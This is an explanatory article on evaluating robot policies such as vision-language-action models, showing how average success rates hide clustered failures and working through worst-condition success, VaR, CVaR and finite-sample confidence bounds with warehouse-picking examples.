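# Average success rates and worst-case failure in robot policies

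## What a robot's success rate measures and what averaging removes

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. In current research it is usually a trained neural network. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the scissors in the other bin", and output robot motions. To build a VLA, developers typically start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

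A robot policy's success rate is the share of attempts that end with the task done. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call it the dominant metric in the field. The rate is an average over everything that varied during the test, so it can be high even when the policy fails almost every time under particular conditions, such as a moved camera or an unfamiliar object.

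### From single attempts to a percentage

In warehouse order picking, for example, a robot arm moves items from one bin to another. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) uses such a task, with a two-fingered gripper, one camera over the robot's shoulder, another on its wrist, and four kinds of item: wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy. Rollouts in *PhAIL* contain many picks, but treating each pick as one rollout keeps the arithmetic simple.

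A condition is one specified setting of the test, such as using a pair of scissors as the item or moving the camera three centimetres to the left. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) recommend varying the position and number of objects, surface textures, lighting and camera position. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one of these while the task stays the same.

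To obtain a success rate, a tester decides what counts as success, arranges the scene, lets the policy run until it finishes or runs out of time, notes pass or fail, and repeats the process. Testers can disagree even about what counts as success. Kress-Gazit et al. report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two scored the run a failure and one a success.

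Rollouts on real hardware are slow, and papers usually report 10 to 20 per condition, which leaves a wide margin of error. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±19 percentage points for a success rate near 90% over ten rollouts. Even with 70 rollouts, an observed 90% has an interval from 80.5% to 95.9%, according to NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*.

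These intervals account only for sample size. The usual calculation assumes that each rollout is an independent draw with the same chance of success, an assumption that *Memory Without Curation* (2026) states before pooling results across tasks. More rollouts give a better estimate of the average chance, but they don't reveal that the chance is 100% for spoons and zero for batteries unless somebody sorts the results by item.

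Much of the simulated evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 table-top tasks with 50 human demonstrations per task. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks over time, but it now also serves as a general test of VLAs. These tests commonly use four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and the multi-step Long), and *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses 50 fixed starting states per task. Scores are high. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) measured a success rate of 97% over the four suites, and 95% on Long, for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

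### What the average leaves out

Suppose a test has n conditions. Let w₁ be the share of rollouts under condition 1 and p₁ the success rate there, and so on. The overall success rate is then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Very different sets of p can give the same S, so the total does not show which conditions the failures fall in. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on a simulated task with a nut and a peg, running 50 rollouts from each of 80 starting positions across the nut's full range. The policy succeeded 86% of the time, and the hardest quarter of the positions held 94.8% of the failures. Its success rate was therefore about 47% in that quarter and 99% elsewhere. Some concentration would appear by chance, because the same outcomes are used to rank the positions and count the failures, but if all 80 positions were equally hard, the worst quarter would hold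 only about 36% of the failures.

Physical trials can show a similar pattern. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies that scored 72% and 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. A tester who happened to test one policy on the easy arrangements and the other on the hard ones would have reported a large difference in skill. Comparing averages can also hide changes that cancel out. When *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changed the camera view partway through a task, one policy's average barely moved, but 66 cases went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. Some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

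Pass-or-fail scoring also discards how bad each failure was. In a warehouse, a slow pick delays the work by seconds, while a battery on the floor beyond the arm's reach stays there until a person fetches it. Arkhangelskiy classes a safety stop or an item lost outside the workspace as a hard failure, meaning the robot cannot recover without a person, and records it as a pick that takes infinitely long, but counts a timeout as an unfinished attempt that might still have succeeded.

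Scoring each rollout only as a success or failure can discard considerable detail. On a pancake task, the weakest policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. As Abuelsamen (2026) notes in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a policy that completes most of a task every time and one that never moves can both score zero. Partial credit recovers only some of this detail. *SPECOLA* (2026) examined six failures by π0.5 at stacking bowls, all of which scored 15 out of 100 on the benchmark. It measured how far each had missed each requirement and found that two had failed in opposite ways. A success can also hide errors. In an example from NVIDIA, a policy told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin put them in along with an orange, and technically succeeded. Value at risk and conditional value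 at risk, two measures of the worst rollouts, are therefore of little use without a graded cost for each rollout.

Averaging also removes the timing of failures. Twenty failures in a month give the same average whether they are spread out or all happen in one morning, but twenty in one morning can overwhelm the staff who rescue stuck robots. Picks within one *PhAIL* rollout share the same initial heap of items and the same view, so their outcomes are correlated. Arkhangelskiy estimates uncertainty by resampling whole rollouts because resampling single picks produces intervals that are too narrow. The dependence is more direct in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks without resets, where each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left. If every robot in a fleet runs the same policy, one unfamiliar type of item can stop them all, which is called a common-cause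 failure.

The test's designer chooses the weights in the sum, and these may not match the operating distribution, which is how often each condition occurs where the robot actually works. A test may split its picks equally among spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, while the site ships mostly batteries. The choice of weights can also change which policy ranks first. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six policies on 200 situations in the simulator RoboTwin in which something had already gone wrong. On the same rollouts, LingBot-VA came first at 59.5% when every situation had equal weight, but Fast-WAM came first at 55.6% when each of nine categories of situation had equal weight.

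### Two robots that both score 95%

Robot A fails 5% of its picks at random, whatever the item. Robot B always fails on one item type, which makes up 5% of the test, and never fails on anything else.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the test | 95% | 95% |
| Success rate on its worst item type | 95% | 0% |
| Success on the test with one retry after a failure | 99.75% | 95% |
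| Success at a site where the difficult type is 40% of items | 95% | 60% |

Worst-condition success is the lowest success rate among a stated set of conditions, and it immediately shows the difference between the two robots. Robot A's failures are random, so with one retry it fails a pick only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Robot B fails on particular items, so retrying the same item doesn't help. At the new site, Robot B always picks 60% of the items correctly and never picks the other 40%.

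A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long job. If each of twenty independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So if an order has twenty items and a single failed pick spoils it, Robot A would complete roughly one order in three. Allowing one retry per item would raise the share of completed orders to about 95%.

Robot B's result depends on how items arrive. If each order mixes items at random in the proportions of the test, it also completes 36% of orders, and retries do not help. If each order contains twenty items of a single type, it completes 95% of orders and fails on every item in the rest. Clustered failures can therefore be better than scattered ones if somebody knows which items the robot fails on and sends them to a person.

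A short test may miss the item type that Robot B fails on. If a tester draws twenty picks at random from the same mix, there is a 36% chance that this type never comes up, and Robot B then scores 100%. Recording the item type beside each result takes little effort and can show whether failures are concentrated on one type. With twenty equally common types, the chance that three failures by Robot A all land on the same type is 1 in 400, so three such failures are already good reason to suspect a robot like B.

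Real policies' failures depend partly on the starting state and partly on chance. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), 69 of 140 selected policy failures on LIBERO began from starting states where other rollouts had succeeded, so the starting state alone did not determine the outcome. The nut-and-peg results give a rough estimate of how much a retry helps. If all starting positions were equally hard, one retry would raise the success rate from 86% to 98%. With failures concentrated in certain starting positions, as Ankile and colleagues found, a retry from the same position would raise it to 93% at most.

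That estimate assumes that someone puts the nut back. Without a reset, the robot has to continue from wherever its failed attempt left things. Landeg and Tambe doubled the time allowed on LIBERO-Long, which raised success rates by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points across three VLAs. On RoboTwin, Li and colleagues returned four policies to situations from their own failed rollouts, and the policies recovered in 15% to 20% of cases. The best alternative policy recovered in 58% to 70% of the same situations. The comparison is biased against the original policies because the situations were taken from their failures, but it shows that most of these situations were recoverable.

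### Why learned policies fail in clusters

Many of these policies learn by a form of imitation called behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task repeatedly, and the network learns to reproduce the person's action in each recorded situation. The recordings cover a limited range of scenes and are mostly of successes, so they contain little about what to do after a mistake. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead to observations that no demonstration contained. The next action then has little basis in the training data.

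Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visited. If mistakes had no after-effects, one would expect Tε of them. But a mistake can carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where it may go on making mistakes for every remaining step. There are T opportunities for a first mistake, each has probability ε, and each can cost up to T steps. The resulting bound is

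J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a rollout, with a cost of at most 1 per step, π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 10.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach this quadratic growth. They also show that the extra cost is at most uTε if the policy has error rate ε in the situations it brings about itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Where a few good steps can undo a mistake, u is small and the extra cost does not grow quadratically. In their training method, DAgger, the policy acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for the situations it reached, and the policy is retrained on all the data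 so far.

The quadratic bound is a worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that behaviour cloning often works in practice, and that the benchmarks then in use were easy ones in which the learner could match the expert exactly. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), however, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint movements, even if the physical system is stable and smooth and both the expert and the learned policy are simple.

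The behaviour of current policies fits the general account. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a policy that misses a bowl and then carries the empty gripper to the plate as if it held something. *FLARE* (2026) attributes the inability to retry to the demonstrations, in which a given scene almost always appears with a given arm position, so the network learns the pairing. When the bowl is still in place but the arm is somewhere new, the policy fails, even though a second try would complete the task. A toppled object, by contrast, requires a separate skill for resetting the scene.

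Li and colleagues found that on LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.8% of rollouts from normal starting states and in 48% from states where an execution had gone off course. They included only off-course states from which a group of reference policies recovered between 10% and 90% of the time, so the 48% is not an estimate of UnifoLM's success rate after mishaps in general.

Compounding errors explain why a rollout that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, but they only partly explain where failures start. Gaps in the demonstrations are one reason, but Ankile and colleagues spread their training positions evenly over the whole range, and failures still clustered in one part of it. Some positions are harder for the policy. To address this, they collect some new demonstrations at positions where the policy has just failed and the rest at positions nobody has tried.

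### Brittleness, low skill and random error

Brittleness is a large fall in performance after a small or ordinary change in conditions. Detecting it takes at least two measurements, one before the change and one after. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, they ran it again from the same starting arrangements, and it failed all 8 times. If the success rate were still 65%, eight failures in a row would occur in about one in 4,400 sets of eight rollouts. The researchers suspected a shift in the surroundings but did not identify what had changed.

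A policy with low average skill fails often under the conditions it trained for. The compact VLA SmolVLA, for example, completed 61% of LIBERO-Long rollouts in Landeg and Tambe's tests with no perturbation. That figure alone doesn't show how brittle the policy is, because moving the camera may barely lower a weak policy's score yet bring a policy near 100% close to zero. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a study on a physical robot arm, also found systematic patterns of failure that differed between policies, and warns that similar completion rates can conceal them.

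Random error makes outcomes differ under the same condition, so testing for it requires repeating the condition. An appendix to *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports a small experiment in which two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray, twice from each of ten starting arrangements. They succeeded in 13 and 14 of their 20 runs. The first policy failed both runs from two arrangements and one run from three others, mostly because it could not grasp the bar or dropped it. The second policy always picked up the bar, but in its six failed runs it then moved away from the tray or put the bar in the wrong place. Those failures were both runs from each of three arrangements. If six failures were scattered at random over the twenty runs, they would fall into three such pairs about 3 times in 1,000.

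## The mathematics of worst-case metrics

A tail metric is any measure of the worst part of a policy's outcomes. The main ones in robotics are worst-condition success, value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit et al., 2024) places VaR and CVaR between two older ways of judging a robot, by its average outcome and by its worst possible outcome. Using the average can lead a rescue robot into hazards that end its mission, because harmful but unlikely events barely change the average. The same robot can be left with no acceptable path through the rubble if it is judged by the worst possible outcome.

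The formulas that follow use the twenty invented picks below as an example. Each cost is the number of seconds until the robot is ready for its next pick. A cost of 60 means the robot ran out of time, and 300 means a battery fell out of reach and a person had to fetch it. Both count as failures.

| Item | Cost of each pick (seconds) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spoons | 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 | 100% |
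| Towels | 10, 11, 12, 12, 14 | 100% |
| Scissors | 11, 12, 13, 15, 60 | 80% |
| Batteries | 12, 14, 16, 60, 300 | 60% |

The overall success rate is 85%, and the mean cost is 31 seconds.

### Worst-condition success

If a policy has success rates p₁ to pₙ under n conditions, its worst-condition success is

W = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

In the example, W is 60%, the success rate for batteries. W would still be 60% if batteries were one item in a thousand, if the success rate for towels were also low but at least 60%, or if every failure caused a delay of five minutes instead of one.

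W also depends on how the tester divides up the conditions. If scissors and batteries formed a single group of metal items, W would be 70%. If both battery failures involved nine-volt batteries, and the tester listed those two picks as their own condition, W would be 0%. Two values of W are comparable only if they come from the same list of conditions. A condition missing from that list has no effect on either value.

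### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

VaR at level τ is the cost that a share τ of rollouts does not exceed. For a random cost Y,

VaR_τ = the smallest y for which P(Y ≤ y) ≥ τ.

Ordered from fastest to slowest, the 16th of the twenty picks took 15 seconds and the 18th took 60. VaR is therefore 15 seconds at τ = 0.8 and 60 seconds at τ = 0.9. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on how often picks exceed a given time. For example, requiring VaR at τ = 0.9 to be at most 60 seconds means requiring at least 90% of picks to take 60 seconds or less.

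VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the lost battery had taken up 3,000 seconds instead of 300, VaR at 0.9 would still be 60. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a more extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At τ = 0.7, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so anyone choosing by VaR would pick the one with a 20% chance of a ten billion cost.

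VaR can also miss risk that builds up across a fleet. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance per shift of a breakdown that causes a loss of 100. VaR at 0.95 is zero for each robot. But at least one of them breaks down on 7.8% of shifts, so VaR for the pair is 100.

CVaR is the average cost of the worst 1 − τ share of rollouts:

CVaR_τ = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_γ dγ, with γ running from τ to 1.

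At τ = 0.9, the worst 10% is two picks out of twenty, which took 60 and 300 seconds, so CVaR is 180 seconds. At τ = 0.8, CVaR is the average of 16, 60, 60 and 300, which is 109 seconds. At τ = 0, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the largest possible cost. CVaR is never below VaR at the same level. The CVaR of a total also never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. Majumdar and Pavone include this property among their axioms for rational risk measures. For the two robots above, CVaR at 0.95 is 80 each and 103 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160.

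Notation varies between papers. Akella and colleagues index both measures by the share in the tail, so their VaR at 0.05 is VaR at τ = 0.95 here. Many papers also describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR, which is correct for continuous costs but can go wrong when several rollouts tie. In the example, three picks cost at least 60 seconds and their average is 140, not 180. A formula that handles ties correctly is

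CVaR_τ = the minimum over z of z + E[max(0, Y − z)]/(1 − τ).

With z = 60, only the lost battery exceeds the threshold, by 240 seconds. The average excess over the twenty picks is 12 seconds, and 60 + 12/0.1 = 180 seconds.

Akella and colleagues also describe entropic value at risk, an upper bound on both measures that gives extreme costs still more weight:

EVaR_τ = the minimum over z > 0 of (1/z) × ln(E[exp(zY)]/(1 − τ)).

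For the twenty picks at τ = 0.9, it is about 268 seconds.

CVaR still averages within the tail, so losses of 60 and 300 give the same result as two losses of 180. It doesn't show which items caused the losses. It also requires measuring all losses on one scale, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a crushed item.

VaR and CVaR can disagree about which of two systems is better. In *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026) steered three simulated robots to a goal over 30 rounds, which gave 90 results for each control scheme. The robots reached the goal every time, both with a learned low-level controller and without it. The 90th percentile of completion time, which corresponds to VaR at 0.9, was 73.2 time steps with the learned controller and 89.0 without it. The average of the slowest tenth, which corresponds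 to CVaR, was 151.8 with it and 127.3 without it. The learned controller was usually faster but had isolated rounds of 232 and 288 steps. Each tail average rests on only nine results, and the results are not independent because the robots carried what they had learned from round to round. Dong and colleagues present the averages as descriptions of those runs, not as general estimates of CVaR.

### Tail metrics on pass-or-fail results

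When each rollout is only a success or a failure, CVaR adds nothing to the success rate. Give a failure a cost of 1 and a success a cost of 0, and let q be the failure rate. If q is smaller than 1 − τ, the worst 1 − τ share of rollouts contains all the failures plus some successes, and its average cost is q/(1 − τ). If q is larger, the worst share consists entirely of failures, and its average is 1. So

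CVaR_τ = min(1, q/(1 − τ)).

*It begins with a boundary* (2023) shows that the minimisation formula gives the same result. For pass-or-fail costs, the expression to minimise is made of straight lines that meet at z = 0 and z = 1, so its minimum is at one of those points. It equals q/(1 − τ) at z = 0 and 1 at z = 1.

With q = 15%, as in the twenty picks, pass-or-fail CVaR is 0.75 at τ = 0.8 and 1 at τ = 0.9. A policy that failed 60% of the time would also score 1 at τ = 0.9. Pass-or-fail CVaR can therefore give the same score to policies with clearly different success rates, although it never reverses their ranking. Robots A and B both fail 5% of their picks, so each scores 0.5 at τ = 0.9, even though one fails at random and the other always fails on the same type of item.

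*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this relationship for classifiers, including those for images. It concludes that if a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, training it to minimise pass-or-fail CVaR cannot improve on training it to minimise average error. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to many other measures of risk, including VaR-type quantiles. These results hold because a pass-or-fail distribution has only one free number, q. For example, the average of any function f of the cost is f(0) + q(f(1) − f(0)), which is linear in q. Some measures are less informative than the average, such as the variance, q(1 − q), which is zero both for a policy that always succeeds and for one that always fails.

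### Graded costs and grouped results

Tail metrics can add information when outcomes are graded, for example by time, contact force or damage. Suppose another policy had the same results on the twenty picks, except that its failed battery pick timed out at 60 seconds instead of the battery falling out of reach. Both policies would succeed 85% of the time, but CVaR at 0.9 would be 60 seconds for this policy and 180 for the first. Yang (2026), in *NVIDIA shares how to evaluate general-purpose robot policies for real-world deployment*, suggests using speed, the length and smoothness of the robot's path, and partial credit for completed subtasks as graded measures.

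However, grading outcomes does not always help. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that if imperfect outcomes are rarer than the tail share, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. Suppose each pick is scored by the minutes of human help it needs, with one for each timeout, five for the lost battery and none otherwise. Only 15% of picks need help. At τ = 0.8 the tail covers 20% of picks, so it contains every pick that needs help, and CVaR is the mean divided by 0.2, or 0.35/0.2 = 1.75 minutes. At τ = 0.9 the tail leaves out one of the timeouts, so CVaR no longer moves exactly with the mean. A tail metric therefore adds information beyond the mean only if its tail is narrower than the share of rollouts in which anything goes wrong.

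Pass-or-fail results also become informative when the tester groups them by condition. Zhai and colleagues found that their negative result no longer holds if each case has its own probability of error between 0 and 1. In their example, five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four are correct on every input. Any one model has a 100% error rate on its worst 10% of inputs. Picking one of the five at random for each input keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the error rate on the worst 10% of inputs to 20%.

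The same calculation works for a robot, with the failure rate under each condition as the cost. Across item types, CVaR is 5% for Robot A at any τ, but 100% for Robot B at τ = 0.95. In the twenty picks, the failure rates are 0%, 0%, 20% (scissors) and 40% (batteries). CVaR across items is 30% at τ = 0.5, the average of scissors and batteries. For τ ≥ 0.75, only batteries are in the tail, so CVaR is 40%, which equals 1 − W.

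*Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) describes CVaR as the highest average cost that reweighting the outcomes can produce, if no weight grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − τ). At τ = 0.5, each weight can at most double. The grouped CVaR of 30 per cent is therefore the highest failure rate the policy would have at any site where no item is more than twice as common as in the test, if its failure rate on each item stays the same.

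### Bounds from a limited number of rollouts

The figures so far describe only the rollouts that took place. To predict how a policy will perform in future rollouts, a tester has to allow for chance. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives upper bounds on the failure probability, VaR, mean and CVaR of a fixed policy. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the cost distribution, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. The formulas do not depend on the robot's complexity, and they apply equally well to rollouts from a physics simulator, a world model or a physical machine.

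These bounds require the rollouts to be independent draws from one distribution, and that distribution must match deployment. Successive picks from a shared heap are not independent draws of this kind. The bounds on the mean and CVaR also require a known maximum cost.

**Failure probability.** Suppose a policy fails k times in n rollouts. The upper bound is the largest failure rate q′ at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is still at least δ:

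q̄ = max{q′ : Bin(k; n, q′) ≥ δ},

where Bin(k; n, q′) is the probability of at most k failures in n rollouts. With no failures the condition becomes (1 − q′)ⁿ ≥ 0.05. Twenty rollouts without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 13.9%. The three failures in the twenty picks allow up to 34.4%, and the two failures in five battery picks allow up to 81.1%. Tests of VLAs on physical robots almost always lack confidence intervals, according to Arkhangelskiy, yet even a perfect score on 24 rollouts leaves room for a failure rate of 11.7%.

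Precision improves slowly with more rollouts. Yang calculates that a 90% success rate observed over 1,030 rollouts has a two-sided 95% interval from 88.0% to 91.8%. This interval is about a quarter as wide as the one for 70 rollouts, but it requires roughly fifteen times as many rollouts.

**Value at risk.** To bound VaR, the tester sorts the observed costs and takes the k-th smallest, where k is the smallest number for which Bin(k − 1; n, τ) ≥ 1 − δ. The largest observed cost falls below the true VaR only if every rollout's cost does, which has a probability of at most τⁿ. For τ = 0.95, τⁿ first drops below 5% at 59 rollouts, where it is 4.8%, and the bound is then the largest cost in the test. The tester needs 93 rollouts to use the second largest. In the twenty picks, the observed VaR at 0.8 is 15 seconds, but the bound at 95% confidence is 300 seconds.

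**Conditional value at risk.** For CVaR, let M be the known maximum cost and J₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest observed cost. The bound is

[εM + (k/n − ε − τ)J₍ₖ₎ + (J₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + J₍ₙ₎)/n] / (1 − τ),

where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and k is the smallest index for which k/n ≥ ε + τ. In effect, the formula takes a share ε of the rollouts from the cheap end of the distribution and gives them the maximum cost. Setting τ = 0 gives the bound on the mean.

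For the twenty picks at 95% confidence, ε is 0.274. If a person always gets the robot going again within ten minutes, M is 600 seconds. At τ = 0.5, the observed CVaR is 52 seconds and its upper bound is 373 seconds, of which 328 come from the assumed maximum. The observed mean is 31 seconds and its upper bound is 193 seconds. At τ = 0.8, twenty rollouts are too few for the formula, and the only available bound is 600 seconds.

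VaR requires n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(τ) rollouts, and CVaR requires n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2(1 − τ)²). The minimums at 95% confidence are as follows.

| τ | Rollouts for a VaR bound | Rollouts for a CVaR bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 14,979 |

A tester who runs only these minimum numbers of rollouts learns little about CVaR. With 600 rollouts at τ = 0.95, ε is about 0.05, the whole tail share, so the bound is nearly equal to the assumed maximum. Reducing the weight of the maximum to one half takes about 2,400 rollouts, and one tenth takes about 60,000. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) derives a similar bound for robots that observe their surroundings only partly, and its error term also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − τ). Halving the tail share therefore doubles the error unless the tester runs four times as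 many rollouts. Importance sampling, which runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur and reweights the results, can reduce the number of rollouts needed.

The maximum is necessary because no sample can rule out a very rare and very long delay. If one pick in 1,000 starts a fire that causes a million-second delay, fires add 1,000 seconds to the mean, but a test of twenty picks has a 98% chance of including none. A tester can cap the recorded time to obtain a maximum, but the bound then applies only to the capped time. Arkhangelskiy's convention of recording a hard failure as an infinitely long pick makes both the mean and CVaR infinite if hard failures have any chance of occurring. VaR stays finite as long as hard failures are rarer than 1 − τ. Time-to-success curves, which plot the share of picks completed by each moment, also stay finite.

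Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots, using 100 rollouts per bound, δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.7. They estimated the true values from 10,000 rollouts and computed each bound 1,000 times on fresh data. All four bounds held at least 80% of the time, as the theory requires. The bounds on VaR and failure probability were close to the true values, while those on the mean and CVaR were looser.

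The same bounds can serve as an acceptance test, in which a policy is deployed only if its upper bound is below a chosen limit. The chance of accepting a policy whose true failure rate exceeds the limit is then at most δ, but the test can still reject good policies. For example, 59 rollouts without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, but a policy with a true failure rate of 1% would fail that test 45% of the time.

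A weaker guarantee needs far fewer rollouts. If all rollouts come from the same distribution, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its cost is at most the largest of the previous N with probability at least N/(N + 1). For 20 rollouts, that is about 95%. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) proves a version of this for simplified simulators, subtracting an allowance for the difference between the simplified and original models. The 95% is an average over all possible sets of 20 rollouts. If a set happens to contain only low-cost rollouts, far more than 5% of later rollouts will exceed its maximum. The 59 rollouts for VaR instead give 95% confidence that the highest cost in the test actually run is at least as large as 95% of future costs.

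### Why the lowest observed rate is too low

The lowest observed success rate also tends to underestimate the true worst-condition rate, because some conditions have more failures than others by luck. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 90% under each of eleven conditions, and a tester runs 20 rollouts of each. On average, the lowest of the eleven observed rates is about 78%. The chance that at least one condition scores 75% or less is 38%, compared with 4% for any single condition.

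For the same reason, the battery result in the twenty picks is weak evidence. If the policy had a true success rate of 85% on all four items, at least one item would score 60% or lower in about half of such tests.

Vincent and colleagues describe the mirror image of this problem, in which someone tests many policies and keeps the one with the best bound. They imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own fresh rollouts. The policy with the lowest upper bound on cost is simply the luckiest. If each bound has 95% confidence, the lowest of them holds only when all 100 do, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. For m policies, the remedy is to compute each bound with a smaller error rate,

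δ̄ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

This is the Šidák correction, which assumes that the sets of rollouts are independent. If all policies face the same random scenes, the tester should use the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, δ/m.

They tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran 20 candidate motion plans 30 times each, chose the plan with the lowest bound on VaR, and repeated the procedure 500 times. Only the corrected bound reached the 80% confidence they had specified.

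The same correction gives simultaneous intervals for the eleven conditions, so all of them hold together with 95% confidence. Each interval has an error rate of 0.47%. For a condition with no failures in 20 rollouts, the correction raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 13.9% to 23.5%. Concluding that a condition's true success rate is below 90% requires at least seven failures in 20, compared with five without the correction. Showing that the failure rate is at most 5% under every condition requires 105 rollouts per condition with no failures, or 1,155 in total.

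More rollouts per condition reduce the bias. With 100 each, the lowest of the eleven observed rates averages about 85%, compared with a true rate of 90%.

A remedy that requires less testing is to test the apparent worst condition again. The new rollouts were not used to select it, so their success rate is an unbiased estimate for that condition. If all eleven conditions are equally good, the retest will average 90%. The tester should report the new rate on its own, because pooling it with the original 20 rollouts brings back part of the bias. But retesting this condition will not reveal a bad condition that happened to score well in the first round.

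### When deployment differs from the test

Vincent and colleagues also calculate what happens when costs in deployment follow a different distribution from costs in the test. They measure the difference by

α = the maximum over x of P_test(Y ≤ x) − P_deploy(Y ≤ x).

This is a one-sided version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If α is 0.04, then for any cost x, the share of rollouts with a cost above x is at most four percentage points higher in deployment than in the test.

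A shift that the bound doesn't account for lowers its confidence. A VaR bound from 59 rollouts at τ = 0.95 has 95% confidence without a shift, but the guaranteed confidence falls to 91% with a shift of 0.01 and to 45% with a shift of 0.04. The same shift lowers confidence more when the bound is more precise. A CVaR bound from 600 rollouts at τ = 0.95 keeps at least 85% confidence after a shift of 0.01. With 14,979 rollouts, ε is 0.01, so the same shift removes the guarantee.

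If the tester has an upper limit for α, the corrections are simple:

- For VaR, compute the bound at τ + α in place of τ.
- For CVaR and the mean, replace ε with ε + α.
- For the failure probability, add α to the bound.

At τ = 0.95, allowing for a shift of α = 0.04 raises the minimum number of rollouts from 59 to 299 for a VaR bound and from 600 to 14,979 for a CVaR bound. With the same shift, twenty rollouts without a failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 17.9%. If α reaches 0.05, no number of rollouts gives a useful bound on VaR at 0.95, because the shift could move the entire worst 5% of outcomes to any value.

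In simulation, Vincent and colleagues varied how widely a robot's starting positions were scattered. The corrected bounds on failure probability held at their stated confidence whenever the shift was within the amount the correction allowed for. The predicted loss of confidence was sometimes too large, because the task became easier when the starting positions were less scattered than in the test.

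Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α may be hard and depends on the problem. It can also be large. For Robot B, α is 0.35 at the site where 40% of items are the difficult type.

When only the mix of conditions changes, the tester can do better by reweighting the results. Suppose a site ships 70% batteries and 10% each of the other three items. Based on the twenty picks, α would be 0.27, because 65% of picks in the test took at most 13 seconds but only 38% would at the site. That shift is too large for any corrected bound on VaR at 0.8. Weighting each item by its share at the site instead gives direct estimates of a 30% failure rate, up from 15%, and a VaR at 0.8 of 60 seconds, up from 15. These estimates assume that the policy handles each item as well at the site as in the test, and five battery picks account for 70% of the weight.

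## Controlled tests in simulation, one change at a time

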